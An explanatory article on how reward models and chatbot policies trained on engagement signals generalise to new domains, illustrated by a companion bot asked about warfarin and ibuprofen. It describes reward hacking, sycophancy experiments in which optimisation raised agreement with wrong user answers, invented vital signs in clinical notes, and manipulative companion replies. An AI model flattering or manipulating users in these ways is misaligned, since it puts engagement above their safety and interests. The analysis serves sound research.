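# How language models trained for engagement behave in new domains

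## Reward models, engagement signals and what changes in a new domain

Engagement training uses people's reactions to a chatbot's messages to shape what the chatbot writes in future. A recorded reaction used as a training target, such as a like, an upvote, a heart emoji or a reply, is called an engagement signal. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one word fragment at a time. Developers usually fit a second model, the reward model, to the reactions. It gives any text a score that stands in for people's approval. The developers then train the language model, which they call the policy in this role, to write text that scores well.

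Both models learn from a particular set of conversations, and people then use the chatbot for other things. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Text is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training text in a way that matters for the test.

Suppose a company has tuned a chatbot on companion chat, such as small talk, bad days at work and role-play. One evening, a user who has talked to it for weeks writes that her knee hurts, that she takes the blood thinner warfarin, and that she is about to take ibuprofen as well. A useful but dull reply would tell her that taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding and that she should ask a pharmacist or doctor first. A companion-style reply would sympathise about the knee, praise her for looking after herself and wish her a good night. If nobody in the company's data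 ever asked about medicines, no recorded reaction bears directly on the choice between these replies, and the chatbot's answer depends on how its training generalises to conversations it didn't cover.

### From reactions to a trained policy

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe the early steps for Chai Research's companion app, whose bots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They took their labels from behaviour the app already recorded, so no annotator had to read the replies. One scheme marks a reply as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. Another marks it as engaging unless the user pressed the button for a new version. They also used star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

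Labels of this yes/no kind call for a classifier. It takes in the conversation so far and the latest reply, and it outputs a number p between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of the reaction. Its training minimises a quantity called binary cross-entropy, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) set out in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. For a single example it is

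loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

where y is 1 if the user reacted and 0 if not. If the classifier puts p at 0.8 and the user did react, the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. If she did not react, it is −log 0.2, about 1.61, and the correction to the classifier is correspondingly larger.

Paid annotators more often compare replies than mark them one by one. In the work behind InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, contractors ranked between four and nine replies to the same prompt, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. The Bradley-Terry model turns such pairs into scores. It gives the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as

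P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. With scores of 2 and 1, the formula predicts that A wins 73% of the time; with scores of 3 and 0, it predicts 95%. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator actually made. For scores of 2 and 1 that comes to 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. The formula has a behavioural reading too, which Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*: each reply has a fixed worth, the person perceives that worth plus some random noise, and she picks whichever reply looks better at that moment.

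The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, so a score by itself cannot show whether a reply is any good. A classifier estimates the absolute probability of a positive reaction, but the estimate depends on how the developer assembled the data. When positive reactions are very rare, developers often raise their share of the training data. If hearts follow 0.1% of messages in use but make up 10% of the training examples, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a real chance of a little under 1%. The output is still useful for ranking replies.

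The kind of signal does not determine the formula. *ComPO* (2024), which studies the tastes of different Reddit communities, builds preference pairs from upvotes. It counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and still got more votes, so the lead can't come merely from longer exposure.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy. The usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

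average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over the training prompts x, where y is the policy's reply and π₀ is the model from which training started. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the drift penalty. It averages the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) over the replies that the new policy writes, so it is zero while the two models agree and grows as the policy comes to favour replies that the starting model would seldom have produced. Ouyang and colleagues added it to restrain over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. The number β sets the price of drifting.

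If a policy could reach the optimum exactly, it would have a simple form, which Zeng and colleagues give as

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that the starting model has just two replies to some message, a plain one that it gives 90% of the time and an affectionate one that it gives 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β at 1, the affectionate reply rises to 45%. At a stricter β of 2 it reaches only 23%, and at a laxer 0.5 it reaches 86%. A reply to which the starting model gives no probability at all stays at zero whatever its score, since the formula only reweights what is already there.

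Real models have too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z(x), so training algorithms sample some replies, score them and adjust the policy to make the better ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, rearranges the same formula so that the developer can fit the policy directly to the pairs, without a separate reward model. Instead of retraining the policy, Irvine and colleagues have their chatbot draft several replies to each message, and the app sends the one with the highest score.

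Both terms of the objective, the reward and the drift penalty, are averages over the training prompts. If those prompts are all companion chat, neither term directly measures the reply to the warfarin question. A policy can therefore stay close to its starting point on every training prompt and still move far from it on prompts from a new domain.

### What a reaction records

A heart and an annotator's ranking both express a preference, but annotators are assigned responses to rank, while chatbot users choose whether to react. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected them with a screening test, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors worked through the prompts they were given, including tedious ones, and skipped only those whose meaning was too unclear. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han,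 Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's assistant received a heart, and that the hearts were concentrated in bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

A missing reaction is hard to interpret, since most people who leave no heart didn't dislike the reply. Labels based on conversation length have a different weakness. If a reply counts as engaging only when the user writes back, the best possible answer counts as a failure when the user reads its warning about bleeding and calls a pharmacist instead of replying. The label makes more sense in companion chat, where the conversation is much of what the user came for.

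Annotators also have limits. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors had not written the prompts and could misread what the customer wanted, and that the model follows the stated preferences of one specific group of people rather than "human values" at large. Han and colleagues argue for using user reactions because annotators who follow a guideline may not share the priorities of everyday users. That argument is strongest when the user can easily tell whether a reply has worked, as with a joke or a birthday message. It is much weaker for the warfarin question. Someone who has to ask whether two drugs mix cannot judge the answer by reading it, so a heart on that answer would mostly reflect its tone.

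### Prompt shift, response shift and preference shift

Moving a chatbot from companion chat to medicine changes several things at once. One is a prompt shift, where the requests differ from those in training. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) train reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and test them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same group of labellers judged both sets, so the labellers do not change along with the prompts.

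In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different or further-trained model. Lin and colleagues produce one by keeping the prompts of a standard preference dataset and generating new responses with a version of Meta's Llama 3, once before and once after a further round of preference training. Training a policy also causes this shift unintentionally, because the reward model was trained on an earlier policy's responses and each update makes the current policy's responses a little less like them.

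Researchers can also apply the two shifts, in prompts and in replies, separately to the same material. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) translated English prompts, replies or both into French, Spanish and German before giving them to a reward model.

A preference shift is a change in what people want from an answer. In an example from *ComPO*, the same two comments under the same post would draw very different numbers of upvotes, an engagement signal, in the Reddit forums r/askliberal and r/Conservative because the audiences differ. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) lists other sources of variation, including culture, personal values and expertise, and adds that one person's standards can change with experience. Training a single reward model on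 everyone's pooled choices assumes that these differences are small enough for one score to cover.

Outside the laboratory, these shifts tend to occur together. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) treats each preference domain as a bundle of prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and dataset quirks. The warfarin question likewise combines several changes. The request is new, a good reply contains drug names and a warning instead of endearments, and a user who at other times wants company now needs accurate information. If a reward model performs poorly on this question, the failure alone does not show which change caused it.

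### Misjudged rewards and carried-over habits

Suppose the chatbot answers the warfarin question with sympathy and no warning. There are two quite different explanations, and they call for different tests.

The reward model may score the new text wrongly, rating the sympathetic reply above the warning. A researcher can check for this without running the chatbot by giving the reward model pairs of medical replies, where experts know which is better, and counting how often the better reply scores higher. The gap between the two scores can be checked too. LeVine and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert it into a confidence, so that a gap of 1 means 73%, and compare that confidence with how often the reward model is right. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score in a way its designers did not intend, for example by exploiting errors of this kind.

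The other explanation is carry-over, in which a habit that training rewarded in one domain or condition appears in another where nothing rewarded it. On this account, training on companion chat made the policy warmer and more agreeable, and the change extended beyond the training prompts. This could happen even if the reward model would rank medical replies perfectly, because it was never used to score them during training. The habit is in the policy, so it would remain even if the developer deleted the reward model after training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) notes that a system can perform perfectly in its training environments and still pursue a different goal outside them. Looking for carry-over therefore requires giving the policy itself prompts from the new domain and comparing its answers with those of the model it started from.

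A reward model's mistakes in a new domain and the habits a policy carries into that domain can occur separately. In the Chai design, the reward model chooses among draft replies while the user waits. Its mistakes on a medical question would reach the user immediately, but it never alters the policy, so it can't be the source of the policy's habits. If a company instead trains a policy on companion prompts and then discards the reward model, the policy may carry habits into medical conversations, but the reward model can't make mistakes there. Both the reward model and the policy can go wrong in medicine when a developer adds medical prompts to training and scores the replies with the old reward model. Its mistakes then train a new bad habit into the policy. This habit is not carried over from companion chat, since the reward model rewarded it on medical prompts, and more companion data would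 be unlikely to fix it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

The habits that cause most concern involve how the chatbot treats the user. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does, whether fairly or unfairly. If the chatbot explains the bleeding risk and the user decides to ring a pharmacist, it has persuaded her. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people, pressing them or exploiting their weaknesses, as when a companion bot answers her goodnight by hinting that it will be lonely without her. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The chatbot is sycophantic if it tells her the tablets are fine because she has clearly made up her mind. Such a reply may not change her beliefs or plans, and in this case the harm is that it leaves them unchanged.

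Definitions of manipulation differ. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They put most weight on covertness. On their account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not, so open pressure would not count as manipulation. They count deception as a special case of manipulation but do not require falsehood, since someone can manipulate a friend into not flying by telling her about real plane crashes.

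Incentive is the easiest of the four to connect with engagement training. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. A policy rewarded for approval or continued conversation therefore has an incentive to use any behaviour that produces them. It may still never find such a behaviour if training is too short or the data too limited.

Intent is much harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about its moral status and does not excuse its designers. There is no agreed way to check for such planning. One proposal they review, from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, counts an action as intended if the agent performed it, had alternatives, and could expect no better result from any of them,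 given its own model of the world and its own utility function. Outsiders cannot readily inspect either of these in a language model. If a chatbot hints at bedtime that it is lonely, the same words might come from something like a plan to prolong the chat, from a phrase that scored well in training, or from novels in its pretraining data. Leaving intent out of the definition of manipulation avoids this difficulty but makes the definition too broad, because it would then include a covert and harmful reply that a system produced only once, through random sampling.

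## Why a reward learned on one kind of text can misjudge another

Developers usually check a reward model on held-out pairs of replies, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. If the model scores the better reply higher in 98% of these pairs, its error rate is 2%. This is an average, so it depends on how often each kind of pair occurs in the sample.

### What a low training error guarantees elsewhere

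Suppose that in 98% of the pairs in the sample, the better reply is also the more pleasant one, and the reward model always judges these pairs correctly. In the other 2%, the better reply is dull and contains a warning, and the model always judges these pairs wrongly. If the developer moves the same reward model to a health service where the second kind makes up 40% of pairs, its error rate will rise from 2% to 40%.

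The general rule takes one line. Let p(z) be the share of pairs of type z in the old domain, q(z) their share in the new one, and e(z) the model's error rate on that type. Then

error in new domain = Σ q(z) · e(z) = Σ [q(z) / p(z)] · p(z) · e(z) ≤ C · (error in old domain)

where C is the largest value of q(z)/p(z), the density ratio. For the pairs with a warning the ratio is 40/2, or 20, and for the rest it is 60/98, about 0.6. The bound is therefore 20 × 2% = 40%, which the example reaches exactly. Had the same 2% of errors fallen among the pleasant pairs instead, the error in the health service would have been only 1.2%. The average error is the same in both cases and can't tell the developer which one she has.

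If a type of pair never occurs in the old domain, p(z) is zero, so the ratio has no finite value and the bound guarantees nothing. This is the case for the chatbot whose company has no data about medicines. The usual remedy, importance weighting, multiplies each training example by its density ratio, so every pair with a warning would count twenty times. But it can't help where there are no examples to multiply. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much existing work assumes that the ratio is bounded or that the researcher knows it exactly. Importance weighting also assumes covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not, and a preference shift breaks that assumption.

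Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that allows the right answers to change as well. It covers yes/no classifiers, and a reward model that picks the better of two replies is one. Leaving out a term that shrinks as the samples grow, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

The source error is the classifier's error in the domain where it learned, and the target error is its error in the new one.

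The divergence d measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the two domains. Half of d is the largest such difference across all pairs of classifiers the learner could have produced. If one pair disagrees on 3% of companion chats and 28% of medical questions, and no other pair has a wider gap, half of d is 0.25. Training data from companion chats can do little to settle a disagreement that rarely arises there. A researcher can estimate d without labels by training a separate classifier to tell text from the two domains apart and measuring how well it does.

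The last term, λ, is the combined error in both domains of the best single classifier available. It is large when people want incompatible things in the two domains and no available classifier does well in both. In that case, Ben-David and colleagues say, nobody can hope to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone. With a source error of 5%, the 0.25 from above and a λ of 4%, the bound guarantees a target error of at most 34%.

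For language models, reducing one of the last two terms tends to increase the other. A reward model that could only measure warmth would have a large λ, since no rule about warmth suits both a bad day at work and a drug interaction. A model rich enough to recognise a medical question can represent a rule that is right in both cases, which makes λ small. But it can also represent two rules that agree on every companion chat and disagree on every medical question. Half of d is then 1, and the bound permits any error. Methods that reduce d by making the two domains look more alike can still leave λ large. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that bringing the samples closer together can be insufficient when no classifier does well on both, and *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a lower bound on the joint error for methods that learn features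 on which the two domains look alike.

These are ceilings on error. A high ceiling means that mathematics gives no assurance, and the reward model may still do well.

### Warmth and correctness

One common reason a reward model misjudges unfamiliar pairs is that two features rose and fell together in its training data, so the data could not show which of them people cared about.

Suppose the true value of a reply is

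warmth + 3 × correctness

and that in the training chats correctness always happens to be a third of warmth. A reply with warmth 0.9 has correctness 0.3, and one with warmth 0.3 has correctness 0.1. Their true values are 1.8 and 0.6. A reward model that learned the score 2 × warmth gives them 1.8 and 0.6 too. It matches the true value on every training pair, so its loss is identical, and so is that of a model that ignores warmth and uses 6 × correctness. A million more pairs of the same kind would not separate the three.

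Now there are two answers to a medical question. Answer A is soothing but wrong, with a warmth of 0.9 and a correctness of 0. Answer B is dry but right, with a warmth of 0.4 and a correctness of 1.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score (2 × warmth) | 1.8 | 0.8 | A preferred, probability 0.73 |
| True value (warmth + 3 × correctness) | 0.9 | 3.4 | B preferred, probability 0.92 |

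If an annotator chose B from this pair, the learned score would have a loss of 1.31, compared with 0.08 for the true value. A modest number of such pairs would correct the reward model, but companion chat does not provide them.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found in experiments that distractor features with no causal role, noise in the stated preferences and incomplete observation can all worsen reward misidentification. Optimising a misidentified reward in these experiments drove the policy away from the data on which the reward had been learned and into regions where predicted reward was high but true reward was low.

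Some users give hearts freely, and some conversations are happy whatever the chatbot writes. A model that predicts hearts one reply at a time has to account for these influences. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pointwise or Pairwise* that learning from differences between replies in the same context cancels any influence that depends on the context alone. This doesn't always make learning easier, because for linear models the differences can be noisier to learn from than the raw rewards. It also doesn't separate warmth from correctness, since both are properties of the reply and remain in the difference.

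When several ways of scoring text fit the data equally well, training tends to favor those that rely on simple features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models, and models allowed to drift less from their starting point, extrapolate more strongly on features such as length.

### Optimisation moves the text

New text can come from outside, as when a company enters a new market. Optimisation also produces new text, even if users never change their requests.

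The simplest case is best-of-n selection, Chai's method of sending the highest-scoring of n drafts. To see how far this moves the output, rank all the replies that the model might write by score, and let u be a reply's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draft is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n lands at position u with density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the top replies become up to n times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected replies gives the drift, in the same units as the KL penalty:

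log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). At n = 100 it is about 3.6 nats.

Researchers long quoted this expression as the exact drift, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. They gave the example of a model with two equally likely replies. Even if the model always sends the better one, its drift is only log 2, or 0.69, whereas the expression grows without limit as the number of drafts increases. At n = 4, the model's true drift is 0.46. The expression is nearly exact when the drafts are unlikely to include the same reply twice, which is normal for long answers.

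A drift of 0.64 is small as an average, but the damage depends on where the reward model's errors lie. Suppose the reward model judges ordinary drafts very accurately, but one reply in a thousand is bad and it ranks that reply above everything else. If it chooses from four drafts, the user sees a bad reply 0.4% of the time. This rises to 9.5% with a hundred drafts and 63% with a thousand.

Training the policy can make rare replies far more common, because the optimal policy multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β) before normalization, where r is the reward and β sets the penalty on drift from the original model. Suppose a model writes bad replies 1% of the time, and the reward model gives them 1 when the correct reward is −1, but correctly gives good replies 0. The reward model's mean squared error on the model's output before training is only 0.04. Yet the optimal policy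 writes bad replies 60% of the time with β at 0.2, and almost all the time with β at 0.1.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse this situation and arrive back at the density ratio. Measure a policy by its true reward minus the drift penalty. The trained policy's shortfall against the best possible one is then at most

(1 / 2β) · C · V

where V is the variance of the reward's error on the text that experts have checked. C is the largest density ratio between that text and the output of any policy on the path from the trained one to the ideal one. Checking more samples of ordinary output reduces V but leaves C enormous if the optimised policy writes things that ordinary output seldom contains.

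In their test on sycophancy, a Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced belief in a wrong answer, and it could give only the correct answer or the user's. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising it against an LLM judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised that to 37.7%. Correcting the judge on 256 answers drawn from the original model left the error above 33%, because only 3% of those answers repeated the user's mistake. When the 256 answers came from a distribution that favours what optimisation might seek out, the error fell to 2.1%. The researchers had told the judge to reward agreement, and they calculated the optimal policy instead of training one, so the experiment isolates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs. In a second experiment, they trained a model to write clinical notes, using a judge that rewarded completeness.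 Before training, one language model graded eight ordinary notes, and another used those grades to rewrite the judge's instructions. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8%. The grading model, not a physician, flagged the inventions.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) examines how bad a policy can be in an idealised setting, with finitely many situations and actions and a policy optimised fully against the learned reward. The reward model's error is its average distance from the true reward over a fixed training distribution, relative to the true reward's range. For any training distribution that gives some weight to every action in every situation, a low enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any error target set in advance, there are training distributions under which a reward model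 can meet the target and still produce a very bad policy. As in the construction above, this can happen when the reward model overrates some bad behaviour that makes up less of the data than the permitted error. Fluri, Lang and colleagues also show that similar failures remain possible with a drift penalty.

That is a statement about existence. It leaves open how often ordinary training would land on such a reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar result by another route and attach a size to it. For any method of choosing replies with an imperfect reward model, there is a case in which it falls short of a good policy by at least

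¼ · √(C · ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's replies. C is the coverage coefficient, which measures how many times likelier the good policy is than the starting model to produce a given reply, averaged over the good policy's replies. With C at 100 and ε² at 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25 on a scale that may run only from 0 to 1. They show that with best-of-n, the shortfall can keep growing with the square root of n, the number of drafts. They also offer a more cautious selection rule whose guarantee does not worsen as n grows.

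Between these extremes lies the pattern that experiments usually find. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and found that true reward at first rises with the square root of the drift and later declines. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data. In their model, which treats the true values of replies as independent draws from a bell curve, the gain from optimising is at most

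σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true values, K the drift, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Drift beyond the logarithm buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, fit a curve of this shape closely.

The tests used requests of the kind the data covered, but changing p gives some idea of what happens in a new domain. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 0.1, the logarithm is 9.9. If the comparisons are so much less relevant to the new requests that p is 0.00001, the logarithm falls to 1.1. A drift that was safe in companion chat would then be far too large for medicine.

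### One set of parameters

Apart from any problem with the reward, a language model's habits carry over into new domains because the same parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, produce both its small talk and its medical answers. An adjustment made for one can therefore alter the other.

Training a model on one prompt can also change its replies to other prompts. To a first approximation, the change in another reply is proportional to the overlap between the two replies' gradients, which are the lists of parameter changes that would make each reply more likely. For example, training the chatbot to be more affectionate at bedtime also makes it more affectionate when a user mentions a sore knee, if similar parameter changes produce both effects.

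A toy policy makes the point concrete. It chooses between a plain and an affectionate reply. In companion mode it starts out affectionate 10% of the time, and in medical mode 1%. It has two adjustable numbers, both starting at zero: a, which raises the log-odds of affection everywhere, and c, which raises them in companion mode only. As before, the reward model scores the affectionate reply 2 points higher, β is 1, and all training takes place in companion mode. The optimum there is a rise of 2 in the log-odds, which takes affection to 45%. The policy can get there in several ways:

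| How training produces the rise | Affectionate in companion mode | Affectionate in medical mode |
|---|---|---|
| c rises by 2 | 45% | 1% |
| a and c rise by 1 each | 45% | 2.7% |
| a rises by 2 | 45% | 6.9% |

The reward and drift penalty are the same in all three rows because both are averages over companion prompts. Plain gradient training would produce the middle row, because a and c have the same effect in companion mode and so receive the same adjustment. The training objective neither rewards nor penalizes the spillover, but adding medical prompts to the drift penalty would penalize it.

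The spillover in this toy example is simple. Research on goal misgeneralisation describes a more organised failure, which *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines as an agent keeping its abilities in a new setting but pursuing the wrong goal. The standard illustration is the video game CoinRun, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) connects to the confusion of features in reward learning. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so agents could confuse running right with getting the coin, even though the reward was for getting the coin and was always correct.

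*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the definition to any learning system and adds a test. In the new setting, the system must be able to do what its designers intended, but behave in a way that fits some other goal that was also consistent with its training. For the warfarin question, this depends on whether the chatbot can explain the bleeding risk when asked directly. If it can't, its soothing answer is a failure of capability. If it can, and still soothes the user who mentions her tablets in passing, its behaviour fits "keep the user happy" better than "help the user", two goals that usually lead to the same behaviour in companion chat. The definition concerns behaviour and doesn't require the model to have any such goal internally.

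The two failures need different fixes. Teaching the chatbot more pharmacology would fix the first, a lack of knowledge, but not the second, a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that improvements that would normally help a system generalise can be useless or harmful when its goal is wrong, because the system then pursues that goal more competently.

### How much pretraining helps

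Pretraining may, however, help a learned reward carry over to new kinds of text. Reward models and policies both start from a language model trained on a vast amount of text, including medical advice, complaints about bad medical advice and arguments about flattery. Such a model may already represent correctness as distinct from warmth. If so, training on a few thousand comparisons only has to select among concepts the model already has, and those concepts apply to drug questions as readily as to birthday messages.

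If this is right, it weakens several premises. The density ratio was computed over types of text, but two domains that share no sentences may still overlap heavily in the features the reward model uses. The ratio over those features is the one that matters, and it would then be much smaller. The results of Fluri and of Huang and colleagues hold for the worst reward model with a given error, but pretraining makes some reward models much more likely than others. Huang and colleagues also note evidence that standard language models cover good replies well on common tasks, which keeps C small.

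The reward's errors may also be too mild to cause the worst case. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a drift penalty can fail completely if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overratings are much more common than under a bell curve. Some policies then earn unlimited reward while being no more useful than the starting model. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty makes the model more useful. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate that a reward model that ranks only the best tenth of replies correctly can guide training almost as well as a perfect one. But their calculation assumes that the score depends only on a reply's true quality, which is not the case in the warmth example,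 where two equally good replies can get very different scores.

Broad concepts from pretraining help a reward model generalise whatever its labels reward, so pretraining is a weaker safeguard when the labels measure engagement. If the labels reward correctness, the model should recognise correctness in medicine. If they record the hearts users give to replies, a capable model may learn just as well what earns a heart, and accurately predict that a frightened user will prefer to hear that her tablets are fine. More hearts from medical conversations would only confirm that prediction. Shared concepts can help the policy carry honesty learned in one domain into another, but they can spread flattery the same way.

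## Tests of reward models on text they were not trained on

Experiments can show how well pretraining prepares a reward model for a new domain. Researchers usually keep the model fixed, change the text, and measure how often the model still gives the better reply in a pair the higher score. This percentage is the model's accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

### Translated and scrambled text

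In 2023 LeVine and colleagues tested a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, on summaries of English texts. It picked the better summary 72.3% of the time. They then repeated the test with translations into French, Spanish and German. Averaged over the three languages, accuracy fell by only two points when they translated the source texts but left the summaries in English (a prompt shift). It fell to 65.7% when they translated only the summaries, and to 64.4% when they translated both.

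The model's confidence also matched its accuracy less closely when the summaries were translated. The researchers sorted its predictions into ten bins by confidence, measured the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The average gap was 14.5 percentage points on English text, 20 with translated summaries, and 10.8 with translated source texts and English summaries.

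The researchers could not vary the degree of translation, so they also scrambled the text by inserting, deleting and replacing words at random, at increasing rates. When they scrambled the summaries lightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, and the model became overconfident. When they scrambled them heavily, confidence fell too, and it matched accuracy better than it had on clean text. A reward model's confidence may therefore be less reliable for slightly unfamiliar replies than for heavily scrambled ones.

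Changing the prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected, even when the source texts were made of random words, which suggests that much of the score came from the summary alone. If reward models for companion chat work the same way, a sympathetic reply would keep most of its score when the request changes from a bad day at work to a question about warfarin. This extrapolates from one model and one task, in which a reader can often spot a bad summary without seeing the original. LeVine and colleagues also say that scrambling doesn't represent any real-world shift, and that the original preference between the two summaries may no longer hold under heavy scrambling.

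### Distant domains and hidden confusions

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built a much wider set of tests in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*. They fine-tuned reward models on one dataset to judge which of two replies follows an instruction better, then tested them on another. Most of their 69 combinations of training and test data are "extreme" shifts, in which the two datasets differ greatly in subject, difficulty or format. The rest are "probing" shifts, which separate instruction-following from something that usually accompanies it, so that a model that has learned the accompanying feature instead makes visible errors.

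The models did well on the extreme shifts. A 30-billion-parameter model from Meta's LLaMA family, trained on Python problems, reached 84% accuracy on US history questions. Training on easy Raven's matrices, a kind of pattern puzzle, gave 75% accuracy on much harder ones. A low score might only mean that the underlying language model is weak in the subject, so Clymer and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy they could reach by tuning on data from the test domain. For the Python-trained model on US history, this ratio was 87%.

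The same kind of model did badly on the probing shifts. In a simplified example from one test, the task is to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt includes an offer of $100 for an answer in capitals. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the answer that broke the instruction higher. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give an inaccurate one, and to replies that repeated human misconceptions.

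Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a crude baseline that always picks the reply the original language model finds more predictable (the one with lower perplexity). The 30-billion-parameter reward model agreed with this baseline on 70% of the test pairs and with the correct answer on only 66%. They considered whether the models had learned to prefer predictable replies because better replies in the training data also tended to be more predictable. If so, the training sets in which predictability best identified the better reply should have produced the models that shared most of the baseline's mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.2. They suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features more easily if they are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, though they describe their evidence for this as weak.

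If this explanation is right, pretraining helps less than one might hope, because it biases fine-tuning towards the concepts that are most common on the internet. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but not, on average, on the probing shifts, and they repeated more of the baseline's mistakes. The comparison only covers models up to 2023 with at most 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens in much larger ones.

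High accuracy on text from the training source was a poor predictor of how well a method worked on new text. For the 15 hardest shifts, ordinary fine-tuning reached 94% accuracy when the training and test data came from the same source, while Mass Mean Shift, a method that looks for a direction in the model's internal activations, reached 86%. Yet across the shifts, Mass Mean Shift improved on the predictability baseline by 12% of the achievable accuracy, and ordinary fine-tuning by 4%. Full success on this measure would have been 48%. Mass Mean Shift still did no better than chance, or barely better, on six of the 15 shifts.

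### Explicit and implicit reward models

Direct preference optimisation trains no separate reward model, but it still yields a score for any reply:

β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

A trained language model can serve as an implicit reward model, which gives a reply a high score if training has made that reply more likely than it was under the starting model π₀. An explicit reward model is trained separately. Developers can use either kind to label new replies for further training, so it matters how both behave on unfamiliar text.

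Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data. On held-out pairs from the same source, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, nearly a tie. On datasets from other sources, it won more than 90%, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and 7% at most. The explicit model also did better when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when they changed only the replies.

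Each reward model was then used to label fresh replies over two further rounds of policy training on new prompts. The starting policy beat GPT-4 in 5.9% of comparisons on a standard instruction-following test. After the two rounds, its win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit model's. In this case, the explicit model, which was more accurate on unfamiliar text, also produced the better policy.

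In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain the gap and show where it disappears. They distinguish a domain shift, such as a move from chat to mathematics, from a token-level shift, in which the words change but the meaning stays similar. Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

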